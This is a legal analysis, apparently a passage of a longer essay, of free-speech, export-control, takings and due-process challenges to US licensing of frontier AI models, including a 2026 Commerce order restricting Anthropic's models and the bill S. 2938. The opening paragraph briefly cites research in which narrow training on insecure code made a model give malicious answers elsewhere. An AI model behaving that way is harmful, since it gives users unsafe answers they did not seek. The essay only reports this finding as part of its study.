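The best contrary argument starts with the rights of the people who use the model. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them, because they had a right to receive it. Millions of people now ask AI models about politics, medicine and law. An examiner who asks a model for bomb instructions judges it by the text it writes, so the permission requirement looks like a rule about content. Training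 a model to pass one test can also change its other answers. Mark and Scher themselves cite research in which training a model to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

Fletcher also wrote in the opinion that encryption vendors had told researchers they kept quiet about the licensing system because they were at its mercy. An AI company waiting for a license would have the same reason not to criticize the president.

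If judges accepted this argument and treated a refusal as an outright ban on publication, the government would probably lose. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the decisive opinion required proof that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A 1-in-500 chance of catastrophe may justify a month's delay under the earlier calculation, but it falls far short of that legal standard.

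Courts may never treat a model's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to do so at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Much of what worries officials is also conduct rather than speech. A test that counts how many computers a model breaks into has little to do with the views in its output. A law limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control, with quick access to a judge, would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but one that let officials refuse a model for harming public debate probably would not.

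### What export-control law allows

In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models without a new statute. It used an is-informed letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

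The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign national, so it also applied to a programmer in Canada.

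A larger problem is that using a model online may not be an export at all. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees. Dangerous answers might count as controlled "technology" if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Access to the running model, which the order cut off, fits worst. Rozenshtein still called the legal basis "facially plausible," but he was writing before the letter became public.

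The letter's text made the government's position look worse. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the department's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department's rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. This exclusion undercuts the government's likely reply that online access should count as an export because it is enough for foreign companies to distill a model.

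Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power. The bill is modest evidence, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already have. The department's own past opinions are stronger evidence that it lacked the power.

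The order was probably unlawful as applied to ordinary customers. A lawsuit would still have been hard to win, because the 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger has to show that officials went clearly beyond their powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued in Washington on June 23, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest," as quoted in War on the Rocks. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion's lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that, in the letter lifting the controls, the government reserved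 the right to bring them back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing.

A new statute would remove most of the doubt about whether an agency may require permission. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Both decisions make it harder for an official to claim AI licensing power under an old export law, but neither is an obstacle to a law that plainly grants that power. The Center for Data Innovation, where Castro argued against pre-approval, also published Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026). A statute would not settle the free-speech question,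 because Congress has to obey the First Amendment too.

### Handing over the weights

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the EPA test data on its pesticides, and a 1978 law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when reviewing competitors' products.

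The result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality, so using or revealing trade secrets submitted in that period could be a taking. Before 1972 the law made no such promise, and the Court held that the general law against officials leaking trade secrets did not amount to one. After 1978 Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data anyway in return for permission to sell.

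The lack of a confidentiality clause in S. 2938 would weaken a developer's claim for compensation, because nobody promised to protect the developer's secrets. Letting government staff test a model and keep the results to themselves would probably not be a taking. The risk of a taking would be much higher if the government gave the weights to an outside testing firm that also works for a competitor.

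Developers have a good reply to *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Court held that the government could not take part of a raisin grower's crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest. The Court reasoned that selling raisins was not a special government benefit, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about safety information on hazardous products. The government would therefore compare a frontier model to a pesticide, while the developer would compare it to raisins. The pesticide comparison is stronger for a model that can help make weapons. But Monsanto submitted research about its products, while S. 2938 could require developers to hand over the whole model, along with the data and code used to make it.

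Even a developer that won its case would normally get money rather than an order stopping the program. If officials published weights that had cost $1 billion to produce, taxpayers could owe a very large sum.

If the government refuses permission to sell a model, it might owe the developer compensation for lost investment, a question Mark and Scher mention but leave aside. The developer would have difficulty winning such a claim. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those acquired legally, partly because the owners could still keep and display them. A developer without a license could similarly still use its model internally, unless the law prohibited that too.

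### Reasons, deadlines and deference

The government must also use fair procedures before it takes away something a person is legally entitled to. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident without considering whether he might be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before the suspension. A developer whose approved model was already on sale would have a similar claim to a hearing before the government withdrew its approval.

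A company applying for its first license has less protection because it does not yet have a license to lose. Congress could change that by writing that the agency "shall" approve any model that meets listed standards, which would give the developer of such a model a legal right to approval.

Officials can act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later. The Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry on that basis in 1908, and the FRONTIER Act's 45-day suspension order relies on the same idea. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept it for an immediately dangerous model.

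Judges would probably defer to the agency much more on whether a model is dangerous than on what the law means. In a 1983 case on nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A developer appealing a refusal under the MONITOR Act would therefore have trouble persuading a judge that officials had misread a biology test. It would do better to show that the officials had given no reasons, ignored evidence or treated a similar model differently. The Cato Institute objected that the June order treated similar models differently, since other companies offered models with advanced hacking abilities.

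Courts can also step in when officials punish a company for its opinions. Anthropic sued after the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk, arguing that the label was retaliation for protected speech. In late August Judge Rita Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless," according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower case over a different Pentagon rule was still pending at the time in the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin's ruling suggests that a developer could challenge a license refusal meant to punish criticism, though it did not concern whether a model is speech.

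Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review for a major proposed rule, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review for the final version. Together these steps could take 240 days, longer than the 180-day model cycle used earlier, even before counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. But companies also use public comment to learn what the standards mean and point out mistakes, so a short comment period would be safer than none.

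### Where S. 2938 is exposed

S. 2938 would be easier to defend than an approval requirement because officials could not refuse a release over a test result. It also covers models based on the compute used to train them, regardless of their output. The bill's weaknesses come mostly from what the sponsors left out.

| Legal question | Strength of S. 2938 | Gap that invites a lawsuit | Possible repair |
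|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | No power to refuse a model for what it says | Covers anyone who publishes weights, with no final date for requests | Exempt academics and small developers, and set a cutoff before release |
| Authority | Clear grant of power that covers online access | No definition of "participate" | List the duties |
| Property | Testing alone is probably not a taking | No limit on sharing secrets | Promise confidentiality and test on the developer's servers |
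| Fair procedure | No license to lose | No reasons or appeal, and fines that could grow during a dispute | Let a judge rule before fines begin |

The most sympathetic challenger might be a university researcher who substantially retrains a very large open-weight model and wants to publish the result so that other scientists can study it. The researcher would first have to join the program and answer the Energy Department's open-ended requests, which is close to Bernstein's position. The exemption in the table would leave the case to large companies, whose claim to be publishing science is weaker.

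The demand for files also raises a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that punished hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest records, because it gave them no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. S. 2938 also lacks this safeguard. A developer that thought a request for its training data was unnecessary could sue, but if the case took 60 days and the developer lost, it could owe at least $60 million. The government would have difficulty arguing that AI is a closely regulated industry, like gun sales, where inspectors have more freedom, because AI has so few federal rules.

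The sponsors also left open whether the fine is civil or criminal and who would impose it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own hearings to fine people for fraud, because they had a right to a jury. If the Energy Department tried to collect $1 million a day without going to court, a developer would claim the same right, though a court might decide that it does not apply to safety penalties.
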